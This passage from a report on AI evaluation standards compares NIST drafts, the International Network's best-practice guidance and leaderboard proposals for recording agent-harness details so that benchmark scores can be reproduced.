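| Document or programme | Status and date | Term for agents or their software | Binding? |
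|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations | First public draft, January 30, 2026; comments closed March 31 | "AI agent systems" | No, voluntary guidance |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Announced February 17, 2026 | "AI agent" | No, a programme of work |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | Published July 2026 | "Scaffolds" | No, advice for outside evaluators |
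| NIST AI 200-2, on testing AI systems | First public draft, August 7, 2026; comments closed October 6 | "Agentic systems" | No, for use as needed |
| NIST "zero draft" on AI testing | Detailed outline, with the draft text to follow | "AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation" | No, a proposal for a voluntary standard |

NIST AI 800-2 is the most relevant of these to benchmark scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems, and one of its three main sections is about analysing and reporting results. The draft is meant for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI. NIST asked which terms the field should standardize, so the final version could help settle the vocabulary. In July, the International Network was still citing the initial draft.

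A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the uncertainty in benchmark scores. It demonstrates a statistical method on 22 language models and three sets of benchmark questions. The method can give more precise margins of error in many cases, but the questions do not test how an agent harness affects a score.

The International Network's document is more specific about what to keep. It recommends that evaluators save full logs, along with the model version, the provider, an identifier for the exact code, the prompt templates, and the sampling and scoring settings. It also recommends numbering versions of evaluations. These recommendations cover many of the details missing from Epoch AI's record, including the provider and the sampling settings.

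However, the document places agent evaluations outside its scope. It says that many of its practices also apply to them, but refers evaluators elsewhere for how to design scaffolds and set up sandboxes. One source it recommends is the unfinished NIST draft, whose glossary describes a scaffold as a framework that manages an agent's calls, tools and context. This is close to the usual meaning of "agent harness". But the glossary also lists "agent scaffolding" among the things that evaluation software provides, so the boundary between agent harnesses and evaluation harnesses remains unclear.

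According to *Agent Harness in 2026*, the AI Agent Standards Initiative covers how agents work together, security, identity, authorization and communication protocols. These matter to a company that connects agents to its systems, but they don't determine what a benchmark report must contain. NIST's January request for information on agent security (NIST, 2026) likewise describes what agent systems can do, such as planning and acting autonomously, rather than what a benchmark report must contain.

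NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method that organizations can use to design tests for their own goals. A hospital and a bank could both follow it and get results that can't be compared. That is reasonable for a framework meant to be flexible, but it makes the framework less useful as a reporting standard. NIST did invite comments on the definitions of basic testing terms.

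The clearest route to an international standard begins with the zero draft. NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI standards work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee could then develop it into a voluntary standard. But the draft covers AI testing in general, so the standard might contain little about agent harnesses. *Agent Harness in 2026* found no NIST or ISO definition of the term as of August.

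Official procedures are also slow compared with how often the products change. NIST usually allows 60 days for comments on a draft. At the rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured, Codex would go through about 106 releases in that time. A standard could cope with this if it left out the features of particular harnesses and specified which facts to record, such as image digests and code versions, which will remain useful even if every current product disappears.

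A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if others require it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and urges NIST to consider readers without technical training. An insurer could, for instance, refuse to rely on a score without a complete record. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is already linked to binding law in this way. According to the International Network, the code's safety chapter requires reproducible model evaluations, but only from developers who sign it.

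Benchmark maintainers could act sooner than any of these bodies. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a machine-readable record with each submission, check it automatically and display which fields are complete. It could also group results that share a benchmark version and an agent harness. None of this requires running a model or waiting for agreement between companies. The maintainer of a popular leaderboard could require a complete record before ranking a result, but can't control what developers publish on their own websites.
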